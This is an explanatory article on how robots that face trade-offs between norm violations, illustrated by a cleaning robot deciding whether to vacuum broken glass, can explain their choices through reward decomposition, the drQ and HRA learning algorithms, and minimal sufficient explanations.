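# Explaining probabilistic trade-offs between norm violations with reward decomposition

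## What must a robot explain when every option risks breaking a norm?

Robots that work around people must follow norms, or rules of conduct, such as cleaning the rooms assigned to them or not letting a human come to harm. Sometimes every available action risks violating some norm, so the robot must compare how likely and how serious the possible violations are. Planning programs commonly give each action a single score and pick the one that scores best. A person who sees only the score cannot tell which norm the robot sacrificed or what it gained by doing so. Reward decomposition splits the score into parts that add up to it, here one per norm, so that people can see the trade-off. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn which actions earn the most reward.

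### The broken glass

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) simulates a cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a human. At each time step, the human moves to the other room with probability 0.125. In one scenario, the robot finds broken glass on the floor of its room while the human is next door. Vacuuming the glass will damage the robot, but leaving it there will injure the human each time they walk in. The robot cannot warn anyone, and the glass will not disappear by itself.

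Three norms apply, each with a positive weight for how much it matters relative to the others. Keeping all rooms clean has weight 1, avoiding damage to the robot has weight 200, and not injuring humans or allowing them to come to injury has weight 40,000. Vacuuming at once breaks the norm against damage, for a penalty of 200. Leaving the glass for a single step carries a penalty of 1 for the dirty room plus 40,000 × 0.125 for the chance of an injury, or 5,001 in total. This total is a minimum, since the glass is still there after the step. The robot therefore vacuums at once, because that carries the lower penalty.

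This arithmetic uses a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Here a state includes where the robot and the human are, the robot's remaining battery, and what is lying on the floor. A policy specifies which action the robot takes in each state.

The violation probability of a norm is the chance that the norm is broken at least once if the robot takes a given action and then follows its policy. It depends on the robot's later actions as well as its current one. If the robot leaves the glass for one step, the violation probability of the injury norm is 12.5%. If it never touches the glass, the probability rises to about 49% within five steps and 74% within ten, and continues to approach certainty.

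Severity is how bad a violation is if it happens, on the scale set for that norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz use a very simple scale, which assigns every injury a violation cost of 40,000, whether it is a scratched toe or a severed artery. Expected violation cost is the average cost of violations over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that probability multiplied by severity has been a technical meaning of "risk" since an influential reactor safety study of 1975, and is now the standard meaning in many disciplines.

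Kasenberg and Scheutz define a norm conflict as two obligations that the agent cannot fulfil together. By that definition, the norms against damage and injury do not conflict within a single step, because the robot could leave the glass alone and, seven times out of eight, end the step undamaged with the human unhurt. The only drawback of that option is the one-in-eight chance of damage or injury.

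In another scenario, vacuuming a puddle of water would damage the robot, but the water is harmless to humans and evaporates in three steps. The penalty is 2.97 for leaving the floor dirty while waiting and 200 for vacuuming, so the robot waits. Anyone can check that decision by watching the floor dry, but in the glass scenario there may be nothing to watch.

### How the planner suspends a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz write each norm as a formula in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until". The cleaning norm, for instance, is "always: the rooms are clean". A standard algorithm turns each formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks step by step whether the robot is still on course to satisfy the formula.

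Earlier planners could use such automata to find the policy most likely to satisfy a formula, but this works badly for norms. The human in the simulation keeps making messes and the robot has to recharge, so "always clean" is certain to fail eventually. Every policy then has zero probability of success, and the planner cannot rank a diligent robot above an idle one.

Their solution is to let the robot suspend a norm in exchange for a penalty. At every step, the robot picks a physical action and chooses to "keep" or "suspend" each norm. If it keeps the norm, the automaton moves on as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays where it was, as though the step had not happened, and the robot receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight. A discount factor of 0.99 per step shrinks later penalties, so even an endless suspension has a finite total. For example, giving up on clean rooms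 forever adds up to a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The planner then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total penalty.

A further scenario shows how much the decision depends on the available actions. The glass is the same, but the robot can now warn the human, who may be on the phone, and a fourth norm with weight 5 forbids interrupting. Reaching the human takes one step, after which they are still talking with probability 0.8, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 3.96. Adding 100 for leaving the glass on the floor permanently gives 103.96, which is less than the 200 for vacuuming. The robot therefore interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is. The weights on injury and damage are unchanged, but one extra action changed the decision. An explanation of the original choice is therefore incomplete unless it mentions that the robot could not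 warn the human.

Real robots may not know what their options are. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues, 2018) calls a situation a "moral quasi-dilemma" if it resembles a moral dilemma but the agent is unsure whether some plan would satisfy every norm. The cleaning robot does not face this uncertainty, because its designers gave it a complete model.

Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge the planner's limits. Someone has to supply the norms and their weights in advance, and the robot has to know every transition probability. Time and memory grow exponentially with the number of norms, because each norm can be kept or suspended at each step. Four norms allow 16 combinations, and twenty would allow more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz also call it debatable whether a future wrong should count for less than a present one, as discounting implies. They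 leave for future work a way for the robot to justify behaviour that observers find questionable.

Two of these limits especially matter for explanation. First, the weights work as exchange rates, which people may not accept. With weights of 200 for damage to the robot and 40,000 for injury to a human, one injury is worth exactly 200 episodes of damage. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection to utilities in general. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, then ten injuries equal one death, which is not how most people see it. Second, treating probabilities as known simplifies the problem, since people very rarely know them with certainty outside textbook cases with fair coins and dice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A robot that cites "0.125" in its defence is citing an estimate, and an observer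 may fairly ask where it came from.

### A one-step version

The full scenario runs on indefinitely, which makes the sums awkward. A shorter version keeps the essentials. Suppose that someone else will remove the glass after one step, whatever the robot does, and let *p* be the chance that the human walks in and gets hurt before then. Vacuuming costs 200 for certain. Leaving the glass costs 1 + 40,000*p* on average. With *p* at 0.125 the possible outcomes are these:

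| Action | What happens | Chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | The robot takes damage | 1 | 200 |
| Leave | Nobody comes in | 0.875 | 1 |
| Leave | The human comes in and gets hurt | 0.125 | 40,001 |

The two actions have equal expected cost when 1 + 40,000*p* = 200, which puts *p* at just under 0.005, or about one chance in 200. A robot that minimises expected cost vacuums above that point and leaves the glass alone below it. Here *p* is 0.125, so the chance of injury could be 25 times smaller and vacuuming would still come out ahead, though only just. Similarly, the weight on injury could fall from 40,000 to about 1,600 before the decision changed. Someone who doubts the exact figures can therefore still accept the choice.

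### An average and a single outcome

The robot compared a penalty of 200 with an expected penalty of 5,001 for leaving the glass. The second figure is an average that nobody will ever observe. Leaving the glass would have incurred a penalty of 1 if the human stayed next door, which happens in seven steps out of eight, and 40,001 otherwise. When the human stays next door, an observer sees a damaged robot and a room that nobody entered. The observer may reasonably conclude that the damage was pointless, because in that outcome the robot took a penalty of 200 to avoid a penalty of 1.

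The same problem arises when the robot leaves the glass. If *p* is 0.001, leaving the glass carries an average penalty of 41, so the robot leaves it. About once in a thousand such cases, the human walks in and gets hurt, and the observer learns that the robot saw the glass, could have removed it and chose not to.

The observer who calls the robot's damage pointless is judging the choice by its outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under a single heavy transport unless someone reinforces it. Nobody does, and the bridge happens to hold. If an option is as good as whatever actually follows from it, the decision not to reinforce the bridge was correct, which most people find hard to believe.

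In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026), agents also minimise weighted norm violations. The paper formally distinguishes the decision that is best given the agent's beliefs from the one that is best given the actual facts, and identifies conditions under which the two coincide, such as the agent's beliefs being true. Its logic does not include probabilities, however, which make matters harder. In the glass case, the robot had no false beliefs and used the correct probabilities for the human's movements, but it still chose an action that, seven times in eight, leads to the greater weighted violation.

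Kolker and colleagues offer a test for telling fair regret from unfair regret. It builds on hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a decision by the circumstances in which the agent made it. In their version, one choice gives grounds for regretting another only if it led to a better result and the agent could have expected it to do better at the time. In the case of the damaged robot and the empty room, leaving the glass would have led to a better result (1 against 200), but its expected result was worse (5,001 against 200), so there are no grounds for regret.

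This seems right, and it also shows what the explanation has to supply. The observer can usually work out the comparison of results from what happened. The comparison of expectations is invisible unless the robot lays it out, and for that it needs the options it had, the chance that each would break each norm, and how much each violation would have counted. (Whether people change their verdict when they get this information is another matter, since knowing how a decision turned out colours how they judge it.)

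*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and found that people usually ask why something happened instead of some alternative, which Miller calls the foil. Here, the question is why the robot vacuumed the glass instead of leaving it. Miller also reports that citing probabilities explains less effectively than citing causes, and that statistical generalisations leave people unsatisfied unless a causal explanation comes with them. "There was a 12.5% chance of injury" is therefore a weak answer by itself. "The human often wanders in here, and would have stepped on the glass" is probably better, though it leaves out the probability that determined the robot's choice. Miller's finding may not fully apply, because it concerns explanations of why events occur, and here the probability was part of the robot's reason for acting.

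An observer can also accept every number and still object to averaging them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second prospect has half the expected deaths, so minimising the average means choosing it, even though a cautious person might reasonably prefer to rule out the larger disaster. In the glass example, this disagreement arises when *p* is 0.001 but not when *p* is 0.125, because vacuuming then has the lower average and also avoids the worst outcome. A robot that ranked the injury norm strictly above the others would not average across norms, and would need a different sort of explanation.

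### Chance in the world and chance in the robot's choice

All the randomness so far has come from the environment. The 0.125 describes how the human moves. The robot always vacuums when it is in this state, whether or not somebody then comes through the door.

There can also be good mathematical reasons for a robot to choose its action at random in some states. Designers sometimes cap one kind of cost instead of giving it a weight. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that the best policy for an MDP with such constraints is randomised, in up to as many states as there are constraints. In the one-step version, suppose the designers replace the weight on injury with a cap of 0.05 on its overall probability, and the robot minimises the other costs. Always vacuuming respects the cap but costs 200 every time, while always leaving the glass exceeds the cap because it carries a 0.125 chance of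 injury. The best policy leaves the glass 40% of the time, which makes the overall chance of injury exactly 0.05 (0.4 × 0.125), and vacuums the other 60%.

Suppose the robot vacuumed the glass on Monday but left an identical pile on Tuesday, when the human walked in and was injured. Nothing about the rooms explains the difference. The robot can explain why it chose at random and why the odds were 40 to 60, but it has no further reason to give for Tuesday's result, and the human may find that explanation unsatisfying. Kolker and colleagues leave randomised policies out of their planner, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

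Kasenberg and Scheutz let the planner have the robot take a random action with a small probability, for a purely technical reason. Some norms require the robot to keep returning to certain states forever, and the lowest-penalty actions may never lead back to them. In the cleaning scenarios, they narrowed the permitted actions in a way that made this randomness unnecessary, so the robot that vacuums the glass does so because of the weights and the probabilities, not because of a random choice.

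## How is an action's value split into one part per norm?

Reinforcement learning ranks actions by their value, written Q(s, a). The value is the total reward a robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later rewards discounted. In the glass scenario, every reward is either zero or a penalty for violating a norm, so the best action is the one whose value is closest to zero. Reward decomposition splits each action's value into component values, one for each norm.

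### Adding up the parts

Let R_c(s, a) be the reward that norm c contributes when the robot takes action a in state s. The full reward is the sum over all norms:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

The component value Q_c(s, a) is the expected discounted total of R_c alone, if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The component values add up in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

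*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves that the parts add up to the action's value, using the fact that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This holds even when violations are related, as when one accident breaks two norms. However, every part must be calculated for the same policy. If the injury part describes one way of behaving and the damage part another, their sum may not be the value of any policy the robot could follow.

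In the one-step glass case with a 0.125 chance of injury, the component values are:

| Norm | Vacuum | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rooms clean | 0 | −1 |
| Avoid damage to the robot | −200 | 0 |
| Do not let humans come to injury | 0 | −5,000 |
| Total | −200 | −5,001 |

The totals alone would justify vacuuming. The rows also show that the only penalty for vacuuming comes from damage to the robot, while almost all of the penalty for leaving comes from the injury norm.

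### From faster learning to explanation

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave each kind of reward its own learning program. Each program reported a value for every available action, and a central arbitrator picked the action with the highest total value. The agent as a whole learned the best policy when the programs used Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next. It did not learn the best policy when they used Q-learning, which learns from the next action with the highest value, because each program then used the action that was best for its own kind of reward.

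van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, used separate Q-learning anyway, because they wanted faster learning. Each part of a reward usually depends on only a few features of the world, so a neural network can learn the parts more easily than the whole. In one test, an agent collected five fruits placed among ten possible spots on a grid, with one part per spot. Their hybrid reward architecture (HRA) clearly outperformed a standard method that used the same network, and it scored above human level on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. They acknowledged that the summed values are "generally not consistent", meaning that an agent that acts on them may not follow the best policy. They were content with a good policy that was easy to learn.

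Robotics researchers still split rewards to improve training. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), for example, learns a separate value function for each reward component.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) turned the split into a way of explaining decisions. This use requires the parts themselves to be accurate, because people read them as the explanation. When the split is used only for training, inaccurate parts are acceptable as long as the agent ends up behaving well.

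### Three ways to learn the parts

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three algorithms: HRA, drSARSA (Russell and Zimdars's Sarsa method, applied to reward types) and drQ, which stands for decomposed reward Q-learning. All three learn from experience. After each step, the robot knows the state s it was in, the action a it took, the reward r_c for each norm and the next state s′. The algorithm then moves each Q_c(s, a) a little way towards this target:

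r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)

Here γ is the discount factor and a′ is a next action. The algorithms differ only in how they pick a′:

| Algorithm | Next action a′ in the target for norm c | Policy that the part describes |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for norm c alone | One that serves norm c and ignores the others |
| drSARSA | The action the robot takes next in training | The training policy, including its random moves |
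| drQ | The best action for the sum of all norms | The policy the robot will follow after training |

In a longer version of the glass case, the glass stays on the floor until the robot vacuums it, and the human has a 0.004 chance of stepping on it at each time step. Each time step that the robot leaves the glass there adds a penalty of 1 for the dirty room and an average penalty of 160 for injury. Vacuuming adds a single penalty of 200, with no penalties afterward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy is to vacuum immediately.

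The three algorithms agree that vacuuming has a value of −200. They disagree about leaving the glass for now:

| Norm | HRA | drSARSA | drQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rooms clean | −1 | −1.1 | −1 |
| Avoid damage to the robot | 0 | −197.9 | −198 |
| Do not let humans come to injury | −160 | −168.3 | −160 |
| Total | −161 | −367.3 | −359 |

HRA computes the injury part as though the robot will vacuum at the next step, which is best for the human, and the damage part as though it will never vacuum, which is best for its hardware. The robot cannot do both. The total of −161 would be the value of leaving if someone else removed the glass after one step, but nobody does in this version.

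Since −161 is better than −200, a robot trained with HRA leaves the glass. The comparison is the same at every later step, so the robot leaves the glass forever. The true expected penalty of that policy is 161/(1 − 0.99), or 16,100, about eighty times the penalty for vacuuming.

HRA can only err by understating future violations, because a policy designed for one norm alone violates that norm no more than a policy that serves all the norms. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that HRA generally overestimates the true values, and that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training.

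The drSARSA column has a milder fault. Its values are for a robot that acts at random one time in ten during training, and so leaves glass it should have vacuumed one time in twenty. The injury part includes the harm from those random moves, although designers normally switch them off once training ends. Making the random moves rarer does not solve the problem, because an explanation needs accurate values for the actions the robot rejects, and the robot has to try those actions to learn their values.

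With drQ, the algorithm finds the next action with the best total and then uses that action to update every part. The damage part for leaving is therefore −198, the discounted penalty for vacuuming one step later, as the robot actually would. Juozapaitis and colleagues took the rule from earlier research on teams of cooperating agents. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes another method, RD², that picks the next action in the same way.

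Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that drQ converges. If the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, then with probability 1 every learned Q_c(s, a) approaches the true component value under the optimal policy. Standard proofs for Q-learning cover only the total value. They rely on each update shrinking the error by a fixed proportion, which does not hold for the separate parts early in training, while the action with the highest total value is still changing. The new proof shows that it does hold after finitely many updates, so the parts converge too.

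The theorem covers algorithms that store a separate number for every state and action, but not the neural-network version, drDQN, which robots with cameras would need. When two actions are exactly tied, the parts for earlier actions depend on how the designers break the tie. For example, if the chance of injury makes vacuuming and leaving equally good, their totals match, but one consists of damage and the other almost entirely of injury.

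### Cliffworld and Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested neural-network versions of all three algorithms in two simulations. One of them, Cliffworld, is a grid with cliffs (−10), gold bars (+10), a monster to avoid and two treasures (+1 and +15). It is small enough to compute the true component values exactly. The neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA learned the best route, and their component values nearly matched the true ones. The theoretical objection to drSARSA therefore made little practical difference in this test.

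HRA failed, and its component values explain why. In the cell directly below the large treasure, the agent should have moved up to collect it, but it moved right, hit the wall and stayed there until the episode ended. Moving up ends the episode, so HRA's value for that action included only the treasure. Its value for moving right included both the treasure and the gold, because each, considered separately, was still reachable.

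In Lunar Lander, an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. The agent gains 100 points for landing, loses 100 for crashing and loses a small amount for using fuel. It also receives shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, for staying upright, approaching the pad, moving slowly and touching the ground with its legs. Agents trained with drQ and drSARSA landed consistently. The HRA agent tended to crash because its component values favoured ending the flight early to avoid penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

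Even in agents that landed well, the shaping rewards governed nearly all decisions, and the rewards for landing and crashing hardly mattered. Near the landing pad, where the danger of crashing should have mattered most, speed and distance to the pad accounted for the choice between firing the main engine and doing nothing. MacGlashan and colleagues later found signs of the same over-reliance on shaping rewards in Lunar Lander, using a different algorithm and a different measure.

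This matters because shaping rewards are not norms. Suppose designers give the cleaning robot a small bonus for keeping its distance from people, so that it learns faster. If that bonus determines its decisions, an accurate decomposition will show that they depend on the bonus and not on the injury norm. The robot may behave well in every test while acting on something other than the norm its designers care about, and they could not detect this from the total value alone.

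Decomposition also exposes some training errors. In Lunar Lander, HRA gave large positive values to reward types that can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights), which produced small early errors that later updates amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues saw predictions for the crash penalty drift above zero and fixed them by forcing the sign. If a robot's norms carry only penalties, designers can check for positive component values, since any such value must be a mistake.

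Learning the parts is harder than learning only the total, because the network must make several predictions instead of one. A simple decomposed version of the algorithm used by MacGlashan and colleagues performed significantly worse than the ordinary version across eight simulated tasks. After two changes to the training procedure, it matched the ordinary version overall.

### Comparing the chosen action with a foil

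Component values become an explanation when someone compares two actions. The reward difference explanation (RDX) lists the difference for each norm between the chosen action a₁ and the foil a₂:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is an advantage of the chosen action, and a negative one is a disadvantage. In the one-step case with a 0.125 chance of injury, the RDX for vacuuming over leaving is +1 for clean rooms, −200 for damage and +5,000 for injury. These differences add up to 4,801, the difference between the two actions' total values.

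Three numbers are easy to read, but a robot with twenty norms would produce twenty. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the differences that settle the comparison. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages: d = Σ |Δ_c| over the norms with Δ_c < 0.
2. Go through the advantages from largest to smallest, adding each to a set until their sum exceeds d. This set is MSX⁺.
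3. Subtract the smallest member of MSX⁺ from its sum. The result, v, is the advantage that remains without that member.
4. Go through the disadvantages from largest to smallest in the same way, until their combined size exceeds v. This set is MSX⁻.

Taking the largest items first guarantees the smallest possible sets. In the glass case, d is 200. The injury advantage of 5,000 alone exceeds this, so MSX⁺ contains only injury. Removing injury leaves v = 0, which the damage of 200 exceeds, so MSX⁻ contains only damage. The resulting explanation is that the robot vacuumed because the risk of injury to the human outweighed the damage to itself. This explanation leaves out the one point for a clean floor.

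MSX⁻ is more informative when no single advantage outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose a delivery robot takes a longer corridor, with advantages of 120 for not waking anyone and 100 for sparing a carpet, and disadvantages of 150 for lateness and 30 for battery use. The disadvantages total 180, so the robot needs both advantages, which total 220. Not waking anyone contributes only 120, which is less than the 150 for lateness alone. The explanation is therefore that not waking anyone and sparing the carpet together outweighed lateness. MSX⁻ leaves out battery use because lateness is enough to show why both advantages were needed.

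How much shorter this makes explanations depends on the task. Erwig, Fern and colleagues tried a version with only the positive set in an earlier paper, *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. Their agent gathered fruit while avoiding lightning, and its reward had nine types. A single type was enough for the vast majority of action pairs. But eight of the nine types were for fruit in different places, so a robot with overlapping and competing norms may need longer explanations.

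A short explanation can be true and still make the robot's choice sound terrible. With a 0.001 chance of injury, the robot leaves the glass. Compared with vacuuming, this is better by 200 for damage, but worse by 40 for injury and 1 for the dirty floor. The MSX consists of the damage advantage and the injury disadvantage, or in words, "The robot left the glass because avoiding damage to itself outweighed the risk to the human." That sentence omits the one-in-a-thousand probability of injury because a component value combines the probability of a violation with its severity.

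### An older and stricter kind of minimal explanation

The idea of a minimal explanation is older than its use with reward decomposition. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) explained policies by filling in sentence templates, and computed the smallest set of templates that completely justified the chosen action. They applied the method to advising students on courses and to guiding people with dementia through washing their hands.

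Their standard is stricter in two ways. According to Erwig and colleagues, the explanation must prove that the chosen action is better than every alternative, while an MSX compares it with just one. According to Juozapaitis and colleagues, the explanation also treats anything it leaves out as having the lowest possible value, which for a robot with norms would mean assuming the worst about every norm not mentioned. Both requirements make explanations longer. Erwig and colleagues consider the method practical only for small problems, because it needs a complete model of the environment and in effect treats each state as its own reward component.

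Still, comparing an action with every alternative can show a reason that a single comparison omits, as in the scenario with the phone call. Compared with vacuuming, interrupting the call and leaving the glass gains 200 by avoiding damage, loses 100 on clean rooms and loses 3.96 for the interruption. The difference on injury is zero because both actions keep the human safe. The MSX is therefore damage against clean rooms, and it omits injury, the reason the robot interrupts. When the alternative is to leave the glass and say nothing, the main advantage of interrupting is avoiding injury.

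Both explanations are correct, but they answer different questions. Someone who asks "Why did you interrupt me?" is probably comparing the interruption with staying silent, and will be puzzled to hear about damage to the vacuum cleaner. So the robot needs to find out which alternative the person has in mind, or explain its choice against several.

### Where a split by norm breaks down

If the rewards for each norm add up to the total reward, the parts add up to the action's correct value, but an individual part may not measure what its label suggests.

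One difficulty arises when a single event breaks two norms. Suppose the designers write one norm against injury to humans and another against harm to members of the household, each with a weight of 40,000. If a resident steps on the glass, the robot breaks both. Leaving the glass now has a value of −10,001, and the robot starts to vacuum when the chance of injury is about one in 400, rather than one in 200. The RDX shows two equal advantages of 5,000. The MSX shows only one of them, since either is enough to outweigh the damage, so it doesn't reveal that the robot counted the same accident twice. It is up to the people who set the weights to decide whether an accident should count twice, and they need the full RDX to see that it does.

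Component values also don't show whether violations happen together. If two norms each have a 10% chance of violation, the chance that the robot breaks at least one could be anywhere from 10% to 20%, and the component values would be the same in every case.

The size of a part can also confuse people, because it depends on whether the part includes its weight. MacGlashan and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum and keep each weight w_c outside its part, so that Q = Σ w_c Q_c. For the glass, the injury part is then −0.125, with a weight of 40,000. The designers could instead fold the weight into the part and get −5,000, with a weight of 1. The robot behaves the same either way, but only the weighted parts are comparable. Someone who sees −0.125 for injury next to −1 for damage might wrongly conclude that damage mattered more.

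Keeping the weights separate lets designers test other weights without new training, but the results can mislead. If designers raise the weight on damage from 200 to 20,000 in the longer glass case with a 0.004 chance of injury, reweighting the learned parts gives leaving a value of −19,961, of which −19,800 comes from damage. This is because the learned parts describe a robot that vacuums at the next step. A robot trained with the new weight would never vacuum, so its value for leaving would be −16,100, with no damage. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, since component values describe one policy and cannot be used to predict what the robot would do after retraining.

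Even on a common scale, a large part may have little effect on the decision if it is nearly the same for every action. MacGlashan and colleagues show this by measuring a part's influence as how much the favoured action would shift without it. For example, if the rooms will be dirty for hours whatever the robot does, both actions have a large cleanliness penalty, which cancels out when one compares them. The RDX avoids this problem for a pair of actions because it uses the differences between their parts.

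The most basic limit is that some rewards cannot be split by norm. Suppose the penalty is 40,000 for injuring someone and 1,000 for failing to call for help, but the designers set it at 100,000 for doing both because they consider the combination much worse. The extra 59,000 belongs to neither norm. The designers can make it a separate part so that the parts add up to the total, but the robot then no longer has one part per norm. MacGlashan and colleagues study only rewards that are sums, although each part may be a complicated function of the state. Many rewards have this form because designers tend to write them one concern at a time.

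If no split exists, a program can try to learn one. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that a reward has infinitely many decompositions, so the program needs a criterion for choosing a good one. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a criterion from earlier work by Grimm and Singh: an agent should be able to earn each part of the reward without earning the others. This suits tasks like collecting fruit from different corners of a grid, but it suits norms less well, because a single action often serves several of them. Vacuuming the glass both protects the human and cleans the floor, so the criterion would count against the split that people would find most natural.

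### Later extensions

Researchers have since connected component values to what the robot perceives, to the actions and words people use, and to the robot's overall behaviour. It is hard to tell which addition helps most. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) found that only 55 of 238 papers in the field compared their method's explanations with those of another method.

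A component value of −5,000 for injury does not show what the robot was reacting to. It could be the glass, the human next door or an irrelevant feature that happened to coincide with injuries in training. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) address this gap in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They used the arcade game Gopher, in which a farmer earns points for hitting a gopher and for filling its holes, and mapped which parts of the screen most affected the component value for filling holes. The map highlighted the scoreboard, which displays the points but does not cause them.

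Their remedy is to train a separate mask for each part of the reward. Each mask hides as much of the screen as possible while leaving enough to predict its part, and the training discourages overlap between masks. In Gopher, the masks picked out sensible objects such as the farmer and the gopher. An agent that saw only the unmasked areas chose the same action as one that saw the full screen about 85% of the time. In Ms. Pac-Man the figure was 66%, and it rose to 88% when training did not push the masks to be small and separate. The rewards in that game depend on each other, since eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible. Norms often depend on each other in a similar way, so using small, separate masks for each norm may reduce accuracy.

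Reward decomposition has also moved from games to simulated robots. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the same update as drQ to train a robot arm to pick up coloured cubes and avoid bowls, with the reward split into one part for colour and one for shape. The arm made the best choice 91% of the time, against 88% for ordinary Q-learning, so the decomposition did not harm performance. Each action was a complete operation, such as picking up a particular object. A small movement to the left could be the start of several different plans, so an explanation of it would not tell people which plan the robot was following.

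They also used templates and ChatGPT to turn the numbers into sentences. Their simplest explanation names the part with the highest value for the chosen action, which is risky because that part may not be why the action was chosen. In one of their examples, the chosen cube scored 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, so the explanation would name colour. But a rival cube scored higher for colour (0.577) and lower for shape (0.426), so shape decided the choice.

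In the same example, the text given to ChatGPT wrongly lists the difference in shape as −0.09, when the scores give +0.09. With the wrong sign, the chosen cube would be worse on both counts and the choice would make no sense. A program can catch such errors before anyone reads the explanation by checking that the differences add up to the difference between the totals.

Language models can also write the decomposition. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), Kim, Chen and colleagues use five language-model agents to answer questions about a trained controller. One agent rewrites the reward code to return a separate reward for each meaningful component, while others check the code and help correct it. The system then splits the value by component and by time, so a user can see when each reward should arrive. They tested it on a controller that regulates the water levels in connected tanks.

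The reported accuracy of 96.7% measures how often users' questions were matched to the right explanation tool, not whether the decomposition was correct. A program could easily check that the rewritten parts add up to the original reward, but many unhelpful splits would also pass. Another concern for norms is that the system looks ahead by adapting a method that simulates the most probable future. That may be fine for water tanks, but in the glass case the most probable future is that nobody walks in. Simulating only that future would set the injury part to zero and remove the reason for vacuuming.

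All these methods explain single actions. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, look for the habits that produce a trade-off across a whole policy. They record a trained agent's behaviour, cut the recordings into segments of 20 steps and group similar segments. For each group, they train a new policy on the recordings without that group and measure how the result on each objective changes.

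One test agent was a simulated two-legged runner that had to balance speed against energy use. With equal weight on both, removing a group of short, slow hops raised its speed score by 34% and lowered its energy-saving score by 15%. Removing a group of long, fast strides lowered the speed score by 29% and raised the energy-saving score by 11%. The hops therefore saved energy but reduced speed, and the strides did the opposite.

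Designers could use the same analysis to learn which of a cleaning robot's habits protect people and which protect the robot. The analysis requires training a new policy for every group of segments, and these policies only approximate the original. For the runner, the policy trained on all the recordings scored 1,781 for speed, while the original agent scored 1,975. Designers also cannot use the analysis to explain to a resident why the robot vacuumed the glass on a particular day, because that still requires comparing the component values for that state.

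## How are the chance and the severity of each violation shown?

In the one-step glass case, leaving the glass has a component value of −5,000 for injury. This is a one-in-eight chance of an injury multiplied by its penalty of 40,000. An injury that was certain to happen and had a penalty of 5,000 would give the same value, and so would a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster with a penalty of 5 million. People might accept one of these risks and reject another, so an explanation needs to show the chance and the severity of each violation as well as their product.

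Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, describe the same problem in a chemical plant that may explode. With a large enough penalty for an explosion, the best policy will generally avoid one, but the resulting value does not show how likely an explosion is. They also think it inappropriate to mix the penalty for an explosion with the plant's yield when human lives are at stake. They therefore compute the chance of disaster separately.

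The calculations for the glass below are worked illustrations that use Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights. They are not experimental results.

### Computing the chance of a violation

Let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let π(s′) be the action that the policy picks in s′. Let v_i be 1 if the step breaks norm i and 0 if it does not. The violation probability P_i(s, a) then satisfies this equation, in which the sum runs over all possible next states:

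P_i(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a) [v_i + (1 − v_i) P_i(s′, π(s′))]

The expression in brackets equals 1 if the step breaks the norm, whatever happens later. Otherwise, it equals the chance of a violation from the next state onward.

If the robot never vacuums the glass and the human starts next door, the chance of an injury within one step is 0.125. Within two steps, it is 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.234. Applying the equation repeatedly gives the earlier figures of 49% within five steps and 74% within ten.

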